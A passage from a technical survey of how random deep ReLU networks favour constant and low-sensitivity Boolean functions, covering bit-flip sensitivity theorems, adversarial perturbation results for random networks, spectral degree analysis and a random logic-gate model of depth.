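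On {0,1}^7 without bias terms, the distribution of T starts out flat and becomes U-shaped as ReLU layers are added. With eight extra layers, it still appears to fall steadily from each end towards T = 64 and is fairly flat in the middle. P(T = 0) keeps rising with depth and levels off at 1/2. The other half of the probability goes to the opposite extreme, which is T = 127 rather than 128 because of the all-zero input.

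On {−1,1}^7, the distribution of T starts out completely different from the one for the 0/1 coding, because every randomly drawn perceptron without bias terms has T = 64. But after a few ReLU layers the two distributions look much alike. The shared-number model predicts this. The correlation between two perpendicular inputs starts at 0, reaches about 1/2 after two layers and keeps rising, so the distribution should go from a central peak to flat at about two layers and then to a U shape.

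In the paper's text, "centered" refers to the −1/1 coding, whose inputs average to zero, but in a figure caption it refers to the 0/1 coding. The caption is wrong, and a reader who relies on it would swap the two results.

A U shape is still far from a full collapse. After eight layers, the correlation between perpendicular inputs is c = 0.83. Under the model, only about a quarter of very wide networks on {−1,1}^7 are constant at that value. The probability of each constant function approaches 1/2 as depth grows, but very wide networks need hundreds of layers to get close to that limit.

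The skew also appears outside Boolean inputs. Mingard and colleagues sampled 100,000 parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, and recorded its yes/no outputs on 100 images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. Labellings that gave most images the same answer were again common. Their theorem does not cover convolutional networks, so this is evidence that the effect extends beyond the cases they proved.

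### All inputs and all functions at once

Mozeika and colleagues use a statistical-physics method that imagines 2^n copies of one random network, each processing a different input, and averages over the weights the copies share. This averaging links the copies through their overlaps. The overlap of two inputs at a given layer is the product of their signals, averaged over the layer's units. The result is a path integral, which is an integral over every sequence of values the overlaps could take from layer to layer. When the layers are very wide, one sequence dominates the integral, and for ReLU networks without bias terms it is the sequence given by the correlation map.

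At infinite depth every correlation reaches 1, so the network computes one of the two constant functions, each with probability 1/2. Mingard and colleagues credit earlier work with noticing that very deep ReLU networks tend towards constant functions, and say their own contribution is to describe what happens at each finite depth.

The path integral also covers networks that reuse one set of weights in every hidden layer. Standard derivations of the Gaussian process rely on independent weights in each layer, and Mozeika and colleagues say it is unclear whether they extend to this case. They found that, in the limit of very wide layers, networks with shared weights and networks with independent weights have exactly the same prior over functions at every depth. Applying the same random layer repeatedly therefore produces the same collapse as drawing new weights for each layer.

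To measure how many functions a random network effectively chooses from, they use the entropy of the prior itself,

−Σ P(f) log₂ P(f), summed over all Boolean functions f.

This function-space entropy is zero if one function has all the probability, and 2^n bits if all functions are equally likely. It differs from H(f), which measures how balanced a single truth table is. The two can behave differently because there can be many lopsided tables. With seven input bits, for example, about 2 × 10^14 tables have exactly ten ones.

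For ReLU networks, the function-space entropy rises at first and then falls with every further layer. It rises because the units in the starting layer only copy an input bit or a constant, so the first layers after it create new functions. At infinite depth, one bit of entropy remains, because the network computes one of two constant functions with equal probability.

Depth by itself does not favour simple functions. Unlike in ReLU networks, function-space entropy keeps rising with depth in random networks whose units output only the sign of their input. If the input includes an appended constant 1, all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n variables are equally likely in the limit. Without the constant, the limit is uniform over the odd functions, which give opposite outputs on opposite inputs.

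Mingard and colleagues reached a similar view after other researchers reported a network whose skew vanished with depth. That network combined an S-shaped activation function with large weights, which drives most pairs of inputs towards zero correlation. In their own experiments with tanh, Mingard and colleagues found that the skew weakened with depth under settings like these, and that constant functions became more likely under settings that pull inputs together. They doubt that any settings drive most pairs of inputs towards zero correlation in ReLU networks.

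The infinite-depth limits come from explicit calculations, but the claim that function-space entropy falls steadily with depth in ReLU networks is a conjecture. Mozeika and colleagues computed this entropy exactly for two input bits and estimated it by random sampling for larger inputs. The theorem on expected entropy does not prove the conjecture, because it concerns H(f) rather than function-space entropy.

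### Functions that sampling never finds

Sampling works well for T, which has at most 129 possible values when n = 7, but it cannot measure the probabilities of most individual functions. For a network with one hidden layer, Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 samples and kept only functions that appeared at least twice. The average probability of a seven-bit function is about 3 × 10^−39, so nearly all functions are missing from the samples. We cannot tell from the samples whether a missing function has probability 10^−12 or 10^−30.

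Depth makes it harder to collect non-constant functions by random sampling, because most draws give constant functions. At 1,000 layers, an estimated 1.4 percent of draws give a non-constant function, so finding each one takes about 70 draws on average.

With 100 input bits, even T can't be computed, because the full table has 2^100 rows. Experimenters have to test a random sample of inputs instead. A network that outputs 0 on a million random inputs may well output 1 on one input in ten million, or about 10^23 inputs in total, so "constant" in such an experiment can only mean constant on the inputs tested.

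## How often flipping an input bit changes the output

With 100 input bits, nobody can check whether a network is constant, but it is easy to flip some bits of a random input and see whether the output changes. De Palma and colleagues asked how many flips it takes to change the output of a random ReLU network. They proved one theorem about the best-chosen flips and another about random flips, both assuming very wide networks on {−1,1}^n.

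### What a single flip does

Rescale the network's final number z(x) to variance 1, and let y differ from x in one bit. The two inputs have correlation 1 − 2/n. Without bias terms, the correlation map has slope 1 at c = 1, so for large n the final numbers also have a correlation of about 1 − 2/n. Hence

E[(z(y) − z(x))²] = 2(1 − c) ≈ 4/n.

One flip moves z by about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for n = 100, while z itself is typically about 1 in size.

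If random flips move z in independent steps, the total change after h flips has variance 4h/n. This variance reaches 1 at h = n/4, so it should take roughly n/4 random flips to change the output.

Well-chosen flips bring z to zero much faster. The largest of n standard Gaussians is about √(2 ln n), so the best single flip moves z towards zero by about √(8 ln n/n). Covering a distance of 1 in steps of this size takes √(n/(8 ln n)) flips, or 0.354√(n/ln n).

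This second estimate contains two errors that nearly cancel. The average of |z| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, not 1. The search also uses up the best flips as it goes. It needs about √n flips, up to a logarithmic factor, and the √n-th largest of n Gaussians is only about √(ln n). Correcting both errors gives (|z|/2)√(n/ln n) flips, with an average of 0.399√(n/ln n), which has exactly the constant in the first theorem.

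### The nearest input with a different output

The theorem puts the average number of flips to the nearest input with a different output at no less than

√(n/(2π ln n)) for large n.

This is about 1.9 for n = 100 and 13 for n = 10,000. In a uniformly random truth table, the average number of bit flips needed to reach an input with the other output is about 1, because almost every input has a neighbour with the other output.

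The proof counts inputs. Fix x, suppose z(x) = z > 0, and consider all the inputs that are h flips away. Given z(x), the final number for any one of them is Gaussian, with a mean close to z and a variance of about 4h/n. It is negative with a probability of roughly exp(−nz²/(8h)). With h = a√(n/ln n), the two relevant logarithms are

ln(number of inputs h flips away) ≈ (a/2) √(n ln n)

ln(chance that one of them is negative) ≈ −(z²/(8a)) √(n ln n).

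The expected number of inputs with a different output goes to zero if a is below z/2, because the second term dominates, and grows without limit if a is above z/2. The nearest input with a different output should therefore be (|z|/2)√(n/ln n) flips away, and averaging over z gives the theorem.

This argument supports the lower bound more strongly than the matching upper estimate. The lower bound only requires that almost no network has such an input, which follows from an expected count near zero. The upper estimate relies more on the simulations, because a huge expected count could come from a few networks that each have an enormous number of such inputs.

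The distance is also proportional to |z(x)|, which one can read as the network's confidence in its answer. De Palma and colleagues found this linear relationship in every network they tested.

### Flipping bits at random

The second theorem concerns the average number of flips needed to change the output when the bits of an input are flipped one at a time in random order, without repeats. If the output never changes, the count is n. The average is at least t₀n, where t₀ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. For a uniformly random table, the average is 2.

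The proof follows z as the bits are flipped in sequence. The correlation between the values of z at any two points in the sequence depends only on the fraction of bits flipped between them. For every n, the values of z are therefore samples from the same random function of t, the fraction of bits flipped so far. This function is continuous by Kolmogorov's continuity theorem, because small changes in t change it by a small enough amount on average. Since it starts away from zero, it can only reach zero at some t > 0, and t₀ is the average value of t at which it first does.

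The theorem does not say how large t₀ is. For a perceptron without bias terms, though, a short calculation gives the answer. For large n, z after a fraction t of the flips behaves like W(1) − 2W(t), where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The output changes when the walk first reaches half of its final value. The time at which this happens has density

(2/π) √((1 − t)/t) on the interval from 0 to 1,

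and its mean is exactly 1/4. So the rough estimate of n/4 is correct when there are no hidden layers.

### Experiments with two hidden layers

De Palma and colleagues tested both theorems on networks with two hidden layers of n units each and no bias terms. They averaged each result over 1,000 random networks, testing each network at one random input. The nearest input with a different output was 0.405√(n/ln n) flips away on average, 1.5 percent more than predicted, and the formula fitted well from about n = 100. Flipping bits at random took about 0.33n flips on average to change the output.

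Searching all nearby inputs is too slow for large n, so they used a greedy search that repeatedly flips the bit that moves z furthest towards zero. They compared it with an exhaustive search on smaller networks:

| Flips needed | n = 50, exhaustive | n = 50, greedy | n = 100, exhaustive | n = 100, greedy | n = 150, exhaustive | n = 150, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.2% | 38.3% | 35.8% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
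| 2 | 28.0% | 28.8% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 14.7% | 16.4% |

On any one network, the two searches must agree about whether a single flip is enough to change the output, because the greedy search tries the most effective flip first. The gaps of up to 2.5 points in the first row must therefore be sampling noise from different random networks. Gaps of similar size in the other rows are weak evidence against the greedy search.

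The table also shows that sensitivity is spread unevenly across inputs. At n = 100, about 38 percent of inputs have at least one sensitive bit, meaning a bit that changes the output when flipped. The infinite-width formula below gives an average of about 6.1 sensitive bits across all inputs at this depth, so the inputs that have any must have about 16 on average.

De Palma and colleagues then trained 400 networks of the same design to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. They turned each image into 784 black-or-white pixels, and the networks averaged 98.8 percent accuracy on new images. The nearest input with a different output was still about 4.33 flips away for random bit strings, as the formula for untrained networks predicts, but much farther away for real digits. Training had moved the boundary between the two outputs away from the data without moving it much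 elsewhere.

In a further run with 20 networks, correctly classified training images were 10.61 flips from the boundary on average, and misclassified ones 1.42. For test images, the averages were 10.47 and 2.30. Distance from the boundary was correlated with accuracy, though this does not show that one causes the other. The result also depends on the task. De Palma and colleagues point out that if a network is trained to return the last input bit, flipping that bit always changes the output.

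### When depth starts to matter

The constant in the first theorem depends on the network only through the slope at c = 1. Without bias terms, this slope is 1 at every depth, so the law does not change with depth and holds even for a perceptron. This follows from the proof, but the experiments cannot confirm it because all the networks had two hidden layers.

The theorem fixes L and lets n grow, but at a given n, enough layers do make a difference. By the small-angle rule, the angle between two inputs that differ in one bit halves after about 4.7√n layers. If they differ in h bits, the number of layers falls to roughly 4.7√(n/h). At the distance of the nearest input with a different output, that is about 34 layers for n = 100 and 130 for n = 10,000. When a quarter of the bits differ, it is about ten layers for any n.

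This explains why two hidden layers leave the first law almost unchanged but raise the average number of random flips from 0.25n to 0.33n. The constant t₀ depends on the whole correlation map, not just its slope at 1. In very deep networks, t₀ approaches its maximum of 1 because most of these networks give the same output whichever bits are flipped.

For single flips, the small-angle rule gives a formula for the expected average sensitivity:

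nθ/π, with θ = θ₀/(1 + θ₀L/(3π)) and θ₀ = arccos(1 − 2/n) ≈ 2/√n.

When L is much smaller than √n, this is about 0.64√n and hardly depends on depth. When L is much larger than √n, it is about 3n/L. The table compares the formula with L applications of the exact infinite-width map, which Jakub and Nica also derive.

| Hidden layers L | n = 100, formula | n = 100, exact map | n = 10,000, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
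| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 64 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 62 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 20 |
| Uniformly random table | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |

Most of the difference in sensitivity between a random network and a random table is present even without hidden layers. For n = 100, the sensitivity is 50 for a random table, 6.4 for a perceptron, and 5.2 for a network with ten ReLU layers. At ordinary depths, low sensitivity therefore comes mainly from thresholding a smooth random function. Depth contributes much more once L is comparable to √n, but by then many of the networks are constant, which itself lowers the average.

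### ReLU networks and sign networks

Depth has the opposite effect in networks whose hidden units output only the sign of their input. Li and Saad (2019), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two types by flipping a fixed share of the input bits and measuring how well the outputs agreed. Agreement rose with depth in ReLU networks and fell in sign networks. For n = 100 and zero to three hidden layers, their formula for sign layers gives an expected average sensitivity of about 6.4, 16, 26 and 34. The corresponding ReLU figures are 6.4, 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0.

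Li and Saad also studied how far networks of finite size deviate from these typical values. They calculated the probability of each level of agreement among their networks' many output units. With three hidden layers, large deviations become exponentially less likely as width increases. In ReLU networks, agreement varies less when fewer input bits change, and large deviations are more often towards less agreement than more. Li and Saad suggest that finite networks may therefore compute slightly more complex functions than the limit predicts, but they did not verify this. Jakub and Nica's result that angles shrink faster at finite width suggests the opposite.

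The low sensitivity of ReLU networks also depends on the weights being independent. Li and Saad found that negative correlations between the weights into a unit make the output more sensitive to input flips. This makes sense because such weights partly cancel the positive mean that all ReLU outputs share. Li and Saad also conjecture that very deep networks develop these correlations when they learn complex tasks.

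Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar contrast for inputs on a sphere. In very wide networks, the expected length of the boundary between the two outputs (or its area, in higher dimensions) is proportional to the slope at c = 1 raised to the power L/2. For ReLU without bias terms, it is the same at every depth because that slope is 1. Networks of step-function units, which output 0 or 1, have fractal boundaries instead. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, these have dimension 1.5 with one hidden layer and 1.875 with three, so they come closer to filling the surface as depth increases.

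As the depth L grows, the sensitivity of a ReLU network falls like 3n/L even though the expected size of its boundary stays constant, because the boundary becomes more winding. On the arc between two neighbouring bit strings, the expected number of crossings stays at θ₀/π, but the probability that the endpoints get different outputs falls to θ/π. A growing share of the crossings come in pairs that cancel out, so they don't affect whether flipping the bit changes the output.

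### Small changes chosen by an adversary

Even when most random changes to an input leave a network's output the same, a small change chosen to alter the output may succeed. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. At n = 100 and two hidden layers, it takes about 33 random flips to change the output, but two well-chosen flips are usually enough. The gap widens with n, because the number of random flips needed grows like n and the number of well-chosen flips grows only like √(n/ln n).

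For real-valued inputs, Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the output of most random ReLU networks can be changed by moving an input x a Euclidean distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Following the gradient finds such a move. Their proof requires a fixed depth and layers that shrink sharply from one to the next. They also trained networks of depth 2 to 8 on MNIST digits scaled to length 28, and found that a move of a few units could change the answer for most digits.

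A linear function w·x shows why such a short step is enough. If w is a random direction, it is nearly perpendicular to x, so the size of w·x is typically only ‖w‖‖x‖/√n. A step of length ‖x‖/√n along w therefore brings the output to zero. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) showed that random ReLU networks of fixed depth are close enough to linear around a typical input for the same argument to work. The proof replaces the assumption that layers shrink with a much weaker condition on their widths.

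Bartlett and colleagues also proved that great depth removes these adversarial examples. With at least n³ layers of a suitable large width, the output has the same sign on the whole sphere with probability at least 0.9. They left open what happens between fixed depth and n³ layers. For bit strings and very wide networks, the bound of 8.9√(n + 1)/L on the chance of a non-constant function gives a partial answer. Once L is well above 9√n, a random network probably computes a constant function, and it is robust only because it gives every input the same answer. For n = 100, 9√n is 90 layers, while n³ is a million.

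De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* that an adversary usually has to change an input by at least about 1/√n of its size, up to logarithmic factors, to change the output. This holds for every ℓᵖ norm (a family of ways to measure size), for any weight and bias scales, and for convolutional networks and networks with skip connections. But if the direction of the change is fixed in advance, the input can usually move a constant fraction of its distance to the origin before the output changes, much as with random bit flips.

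The constants in this guarantee are very loose. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs of ±1, it gives an even chance that no total change below 0.14 alters the output, but flipping a single bit is a change of 2. Experiments do support the predicted scaling. In attacks on 200 random networks with skip connections, at ten random inputs each, the median distance needed to change the output followed the predicted powers of n. Training on MNIST hardly changed the distances for real images, whereas training on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, cut them to roughly a third.

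Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, report that later work removed all the width conditions for fully connected networks. They extend the ‖x‖/√n distance to convolutional networks, where a single gradient step is enough. Their proof requires fixed depth and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though they expect the result to carry over.

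### Low sensitivity is not the same as a short description

Parity has a very short description but the highest possible average sensitivity, n. De Palma and colleagues use it to show that random networks do not favour all simple functions, and state that its probability is exponentially small in n. The mean average sensitivity over random networks is at most about 0.64√n, which alone gives a much weaker upper bound on parity's probability, about 0.64/√n.

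They also state, without proof, that every function that takes many flips to change has a short description. This is false if "short" means a small program. One counterexample is a function on 100 bits that outputs 1 on a random set containing one input in ten billion and 0 on all others. A typical input is about seven flips from the nearest of these exceptions, compared with the two flips typical of a random network, and the average sensitivity is almost zero. But listing the roughly 10^20 exceptions takes more than 10^21 bits, which is short only compared with the full truth table of about 10^30 entries.

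## What the remaining non-constant functions look like

Depth lowers the average sensitivity of random ReLU networks, but any nearly constant function has low average sensitivity, wherever its few exceptions lie. We therefore have to look at the non-constant functions separately to see whether depth makes functions smoother or only more lopsided. In the infinite-width limit without bias terms, the non-constant functions get rougher as layers are added. At great depth, their exceptions are scattered at random over the truth table.

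### One shared number plus independent noise

The small-angle rule, 1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ₀ + L/(3π), implies that the starting angle θ₀ has little effect on θ_L once L is much larger than 3π/θ₀. Neighbours on {−1,1}^n start closest together, and for them 3π/θ₀ is about 4.7√n. When L is much larger than 4.7√n, every pair of inputs is therefore at nearly the same angle, 3π/L, whether the two differ in one bit or in all of them.

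Let d = 1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2L²) be the common gap, and compare all the final numbers with the one for a reference input x₀. For any two other inputs x and y,

E[(z(x) − z(x₀))²] = 2d

E[(z(x) − z(x₀)) (z(y) − z(x₀))] = (1 − d) − (1 − d) − (1 − d) + 1 = d.

The differences √d (e(x) − e(x₀)) have the same variances and covariances if the e(x) are independent standard Gaussians, one per input. Since the final numbers are jointly Gaussian, their covariances fix their whole distribution, and

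z(x) = √(1 − d) · g + √d · e(x),

where g is a standard Gaussian shared by all inputs. This is the simplified model that explained why constant functions take over. There, equal correlations were an assumption, but at great depth they follow from the correlation map. The same limit holds on {0,1}^n without the all-zero input.

Once the weights are fixed, the "noise" e(x) has a fixed value at each input, so it doesn't change between runs of the network. "Noise" means only that, over random draws of the weights, the value at one input is independent of the value at a neighbouring input.

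For n = 100, this independence takes hundreds of layers to develop. Excluding the component that inputs in general share, the z values of two neighbours have a correlation of 0.98 in a perceptron, 0.90 after ten layers, 0.44 after a hundred and 0.07 after a thousand.

### Normalised sensitivity rises with depth

Normalised sensitivity, the average sensitivity divided by 2p(1 − p), corrects for lopsidedness. Over random networks, the numerator averages nθ/π, with θ the angle between neighbours. The denominator averages θ/π over all pairs, and for n = 100 nearly all pairs start out close to perpendicular. The ratio of these two averages is

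n × (angle between neighbours) / (angle between typical inputs).

Both angles shrink with depth, but the angle between typical inputs shrinks faster, so the ratio rises with every layer. The following figures for n = 100 come from applying the exact correlation map L times and do not appear in any of the cited papers.

| Hidden layers L | Expected average sensitivity | Chance that two random inputs get different outputs | Normalised sensitivity (ratio of averages) |
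|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 50% | 13 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 16% | 32 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 7.5% | 51 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.7% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.30% | 96 |
| Uniformly random table | 50 | 50% | 100 |

The small-angle rule gives a rough formula for the last column, n(L + 6)/(L + 4.7√n). As L grows, the score rises from about 1.3√n toward n, the score of a random table, with the transition where L is comparable to √n. With 10,000 input bits, ten layers triple the score from about 127 to about 380, still far below 10,000. So at ordinary depths the non-constant functions are rougher than those of a perceptron, but much smoother than random tables.

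The ratio of averages is more useful here than the average of the ratios. It equals a weighted average of the individual networks' normalised sensitivities, with weights 2p(1 − p), so constant functions get zero weight.

Lopsided functions have a higher minimum score, but this effect is too small to explain the rise. By an inequality in O'Donnell's book, a function that is 1 on a tenth of all inputs must score at least 3.7, compared with 2 for a balanced function. In the deep limit, 84 percent of the weight belongs to functions whose rarer output covers at least a tenth of the table, and for those functions imbalance alone would require a score of only 2 to 4.

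### Scattered exceptions

The formula for z(x) implies that, once g is fixed, each row of the truth table is independently 1 with the same probability, so all tables with the same class count T are equally likely. With seven input bits and T = 64, parity is as likely as the function that copies the first bit, or any other table with 64 ones.

Mingard and colleagues sampled a shallow network, a perceptron with seven input bits, and compared only functions with the same T. At several values of T, functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity were still more common. Class imbalance therefore explains only part of the perceptron's preference for simple functions, and great depth removes the rest.

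A preference for certain class counts survives in the limit. The function has exactly T ones when zero falls between the T-th and (T + 1)-th largest of the 2^n final numbers. These numbers cluster narrowly compared with the spread of g, so zero is equally likely to fall anywhere within the cluster, and the probability of each T is proportional to the average gap between those two numbers. Gaps in a Gaussian sample are wide at the edges and narrow in the middle, so with seven bits, T = 1 is about 18 times as likely as T = 64. About 13 percent of non-constant functions have only one input in the minority class, and about half have at most 12.

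For n = 100, about half of the non-constant functions give the rarer output on fewer than four inputs in a billion, so they would appear constant under ordinary sampling.

Further layers don't change these proportions, so depth no longer shifts probability from complex non-constant functions to simpler ones. It only reduces the total probability of non-constant functions, which falls like 1/L.

The limit also affects how to interpret the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different output. De Palma and colleagues treat a long distance as a sign of simplicity. In a very deep network with 100 input bits, the distance is usually infinite because the function is constant. But if the function gives the rarer output on, say, a tenth of the inputs, almost every input has a neighbour with the other output, as in a random table. An average over all networks doesn't show this difference.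 De Palma's theorem still holds, since it concerns depths well below √n.

### The limiting covariance matrix

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) confirms the covariance matrix behind this limit, in a study of which very wide and very deep networks can learn and generalise. An appendix on ReLU networks without bias terms and with σ_w² = 2, the value that keeps signals at a constant length, gives the same gap, 9π²/(2L²), for every pair of distinct inputs.

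For m inputs, the covariance matrix is therefore close to the all-ones matrix plus a small multiple of the identity. Its largest eigenvalue is close to m and corresponds to the pattern that gives every input the same value. The other m − 1 eigenvalues are of order 1/L². They are equal to leading order, so the network's outputs vary about equally along all patterns that average to zero over the inputs, whether smooth or rough.

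The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the others grows like L², which Xiao and colleagues confirmed numerically. They did not threshold the outputs or study which Boolean functions result, though this requires only the formula for z(x).

Whether this structure is lost depends on the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. For smooth activation functions with a slope below 1, Xiao and colleagues show that every gap eventually shrinks by the same factor per layer. This exponential collapse destroys more of the variation than a slope of exactly 1 does, but it roughly preserves the relative sizes of the gaps, so the remaining variation still reflects how similar the inputs were. With a slope of exactly 1, large gaps shrink faster than small ones until the gaps are nearly equal, and that pattern is lost.

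But a slope of 1 doesn't always have this effect. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, studied smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh and the sine. They found one combination of weight and bias scales at which the final correlation still depends on the initial one at infinite depth, if the activation function has zero second derivative at the origin. At these scales, the signals slowly shrink towards zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, so later layers barely change the correlations. This can't happen with ReLU because it has a kink at zero and treats small signals exactly like large ones.

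A similar limit appears in the neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks change during training by gradient descent. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this kernel, divided by the depth L, loses nearly all its dependence on the inputs as L grows, with a remainder of order log(L)/L.

### From single bits to products of many bits

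Covariance matrices measure how alike two outputs are, while a polynomial expansion shows what kind of function the non-constant part is. Every real-valued function on {−1,1}^n is a unique weighted sum of products of distinct input bits, and the number of bits in a product is its degree. A constant has degree 0, a single bit has degree 1, and the parity of all n bits has degree n. Flipping any bit in a product reverses its sign, so products with more bits are rougher.

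Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, measured how much of the variance of a random network's output comes from products of input bits of each degree, up to degree 8. They studied very wide networks with 128 input bits, 1 to 128 hidden layers and a range of bias scales. In ReLU networks, the share of variance from degree k peaks at a depth that increases with k, and adding layers beyond that depth reduces the share.

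The correlation map reproduces this pattern. Yang and Salman show that, for large n, the share of degree k is the coefficient of c^k when the correlation map, applied L times, is expanded in powers of the starting correlation c. The share of degree 0 is therefore the correlation that two initially perpendicular inputs reach after L layers, which is 87 percent for ten layers. The next coefficients give the shares of higher degrees. The share of single bits is largest with no hidden layers, that of products of two bits with one hidden layer (16 percent), and that of products of three bits with three hidden layers (3.6 percent).

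As depth increases, most of the variance moves into the constant term and the rest shifts to higher-degree terms. Single bits account for all of the non-constant variance in a perceptron, 73 percent after one layer, and 26 percent after ten.

The two movements are linked. Flipping one bit reverses the products that contain it and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum of degree times variance share over all products is

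(n/4) E[(z(y) − z(x))²] = n(1 − c)/2,

where x and y are neighbours and c is the correlation between their final signals. While L is much smaller than √n, c stays close to 1 − 2/n, so the average degree stays close to 1 at every depth. The constant has degree 0 and its share grows, so the average degree of everything else has to rise to compensate. For n = 100, the average degree of the non-constant part is 1 in a perceptron, 5.2 after ten layers, 28 after a hundred and 47 after a thousand. In the limit it is 50, because every product then has the same variance and most products contain about half of the bits.

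Yang and Salman proved that, for any activation function, a product never has more variance on average than a product with fewer bits, as long as both degrees are even or both are odd. High degrees gain variance because they contain so many products, not because deep random networks favour any particular complicated one. With 100 bits, there are 100 single bits but about 10^29 products of 50 bits. The theorem allows all the variances to be equal, and the non-constant part of a ReLU network approaches this case.

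All these shares describe the real-valued output before thresholding. Taking the sign can add high-degree products. For example, the majority of three bits is the sign of their sum, but its expansion contains the product of all three. This doesn't change the conclusion in the deep limit, because taking the sign turns independent noise into independent coin tosses.

Higher degrees can also be useful. When Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks to reproduce random polynomials of 128 bits, the best depth increased with the polynomial's degree. They also tried zero to ten hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR10. Test error was lowest with about five hidden layers when they trained all layers, and with one when they trained only the last. Moderate depth may therefore help by making more complex functions available rather than by strengthening a preference for simplicity. However, Yang and Salman describe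 variance shares as only a rough guide to performance, and other effects of depth could also explain these results.

### Random logic gates

The competition between constant and non-constant functions can be described exactly in a network of random logic gates. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) studies such a network with n input bits and n nodes in each hidden layer. Each node computes a Boolean function of all n values below it, chosen uniformly from the 2^(2^n) possibilities. *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, June 2026) gives a fuller account of the same model. It counts a single gate as depth 1, while the earlier paper counts it as depth 0, which matches L, the number of hidden layers.

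It is easiest to add a new layer at the bottom, next to the inputs. For each input x, the n new gates output a random string of n bits, independently of their outputs on other inputs. The rest of the network then looks up this string in its old truth table. Each row of the new table is therefore a copy of a randomly chosen row of the old one. If the old table has i ones, every new row is 1 with probability i/2^n, and

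Pr[new T = j | old T = i] = C(2^n, j) (i/2^n)^j (1 − i/2^n)^(2^n − j),

where C(2^n, j) is the number of tables with j ones. These probabilities form Fink's transition matrix, and applying it L times gives the exact distribution of T. Population geneticists know the same process as the Wright–Fisher model, in which each member of a new generation copies a random member of the previous one until everyone carries the same variant. Here the variants are 0 and 1, and once one of them is lost, the function stays constant.

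For two input bits there are only 16 functions. The table gives the probability of each individual function.

| Function of two bits | How many | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 6.3% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| One or three ones (such as AND and OR) | 8 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Two ones (such as copying a bit, and parity) | 6 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

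Fink checked the theory by enumerating every two-bit network with up to four hidden layers and drawing two million random networks where enumeration was too slow.

With two input bits, only the constant functions become more likely, but with three, some non-constant functions do too. The probability of each function with a single 1 rises from 0.39 percent to 0.95 percent after one hidden layer and 1.1 percent after two, while that of each function with four 1s falls from 0.39 percent to 0.27 and then 0.21 percent. The constants increase the most, from 0.39 to 7.6 percent each.

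The probability that the function is not constant eventually shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2^−n per layer. If the starting distribution is symmetric between zeros and ones, the distribution of T among the non-constant functions settles into a fixed shape at a relative rate of about 5/2^n per layer. Fink derives a slower rate, about 2/2^n, from the next eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue changes sign when zeros and ones swap roles, so it is absent from a symmetric starting distribution.

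Every value of T from 1 to 2^n − 1 is about equally likely, where T is the number of ones in a function's truth table. Fink proves that, for large 2^n, the least likely of these values is at least 63 percent as likely as the most likely. Since far fewer tables have a single 1 than have equal numbers of zeros and ones, each lopsided function is much more likely than each balanced one. With seven bits, a function with T = 1 is about 2 × 10^35 times as likely as one with T = 64.

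The constant functions together hold half of the total probability at a depth of about 2^n ln(4a), where a is of order one. For large n, the standard Wright–Fisher formulas give a = 3/4 and a depth of about 1.1 × 2^n. Before this depth, adding layers makes lopsided non-constant functions more probable. Far beyond it, almost all of the probability is on the constants. Fink concludes that depth is useful only over a limited range.

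### How far the gate model applies to ReLU networks

Fink points out that the gate model has the same limit as ReLU networks, which Mozeika and colleagues showed to compute constant functions at infinite depth. The two models reach that limit in different ways.

In Fink's random-gate model, a single layer sends neighbouring inputs to unrelated strings, so the functions are not smooth at any depth and their normalised sensitivity is always about n. A ReLU layer keeps neighbouring inputs close together, and the non-constant functions that ReLU networks compute lose their smoothness only once the depth L is comparable to √n. Fink's model therefore resembles a ReLU network only in the deep limit, when most ReLU networks are already constant.

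The models also define simplicity differently. Fink measures the information in a function as the number of bits needed to state T and then to pick out one table among all those with the same T. By this measure, copying a bit, parity, and a typical random table with equal numbers of zeros and ones are all equally complex. The only kind of simplicity in the model is class imbalance, and the "Occam's razor" in the title is a preference for it.

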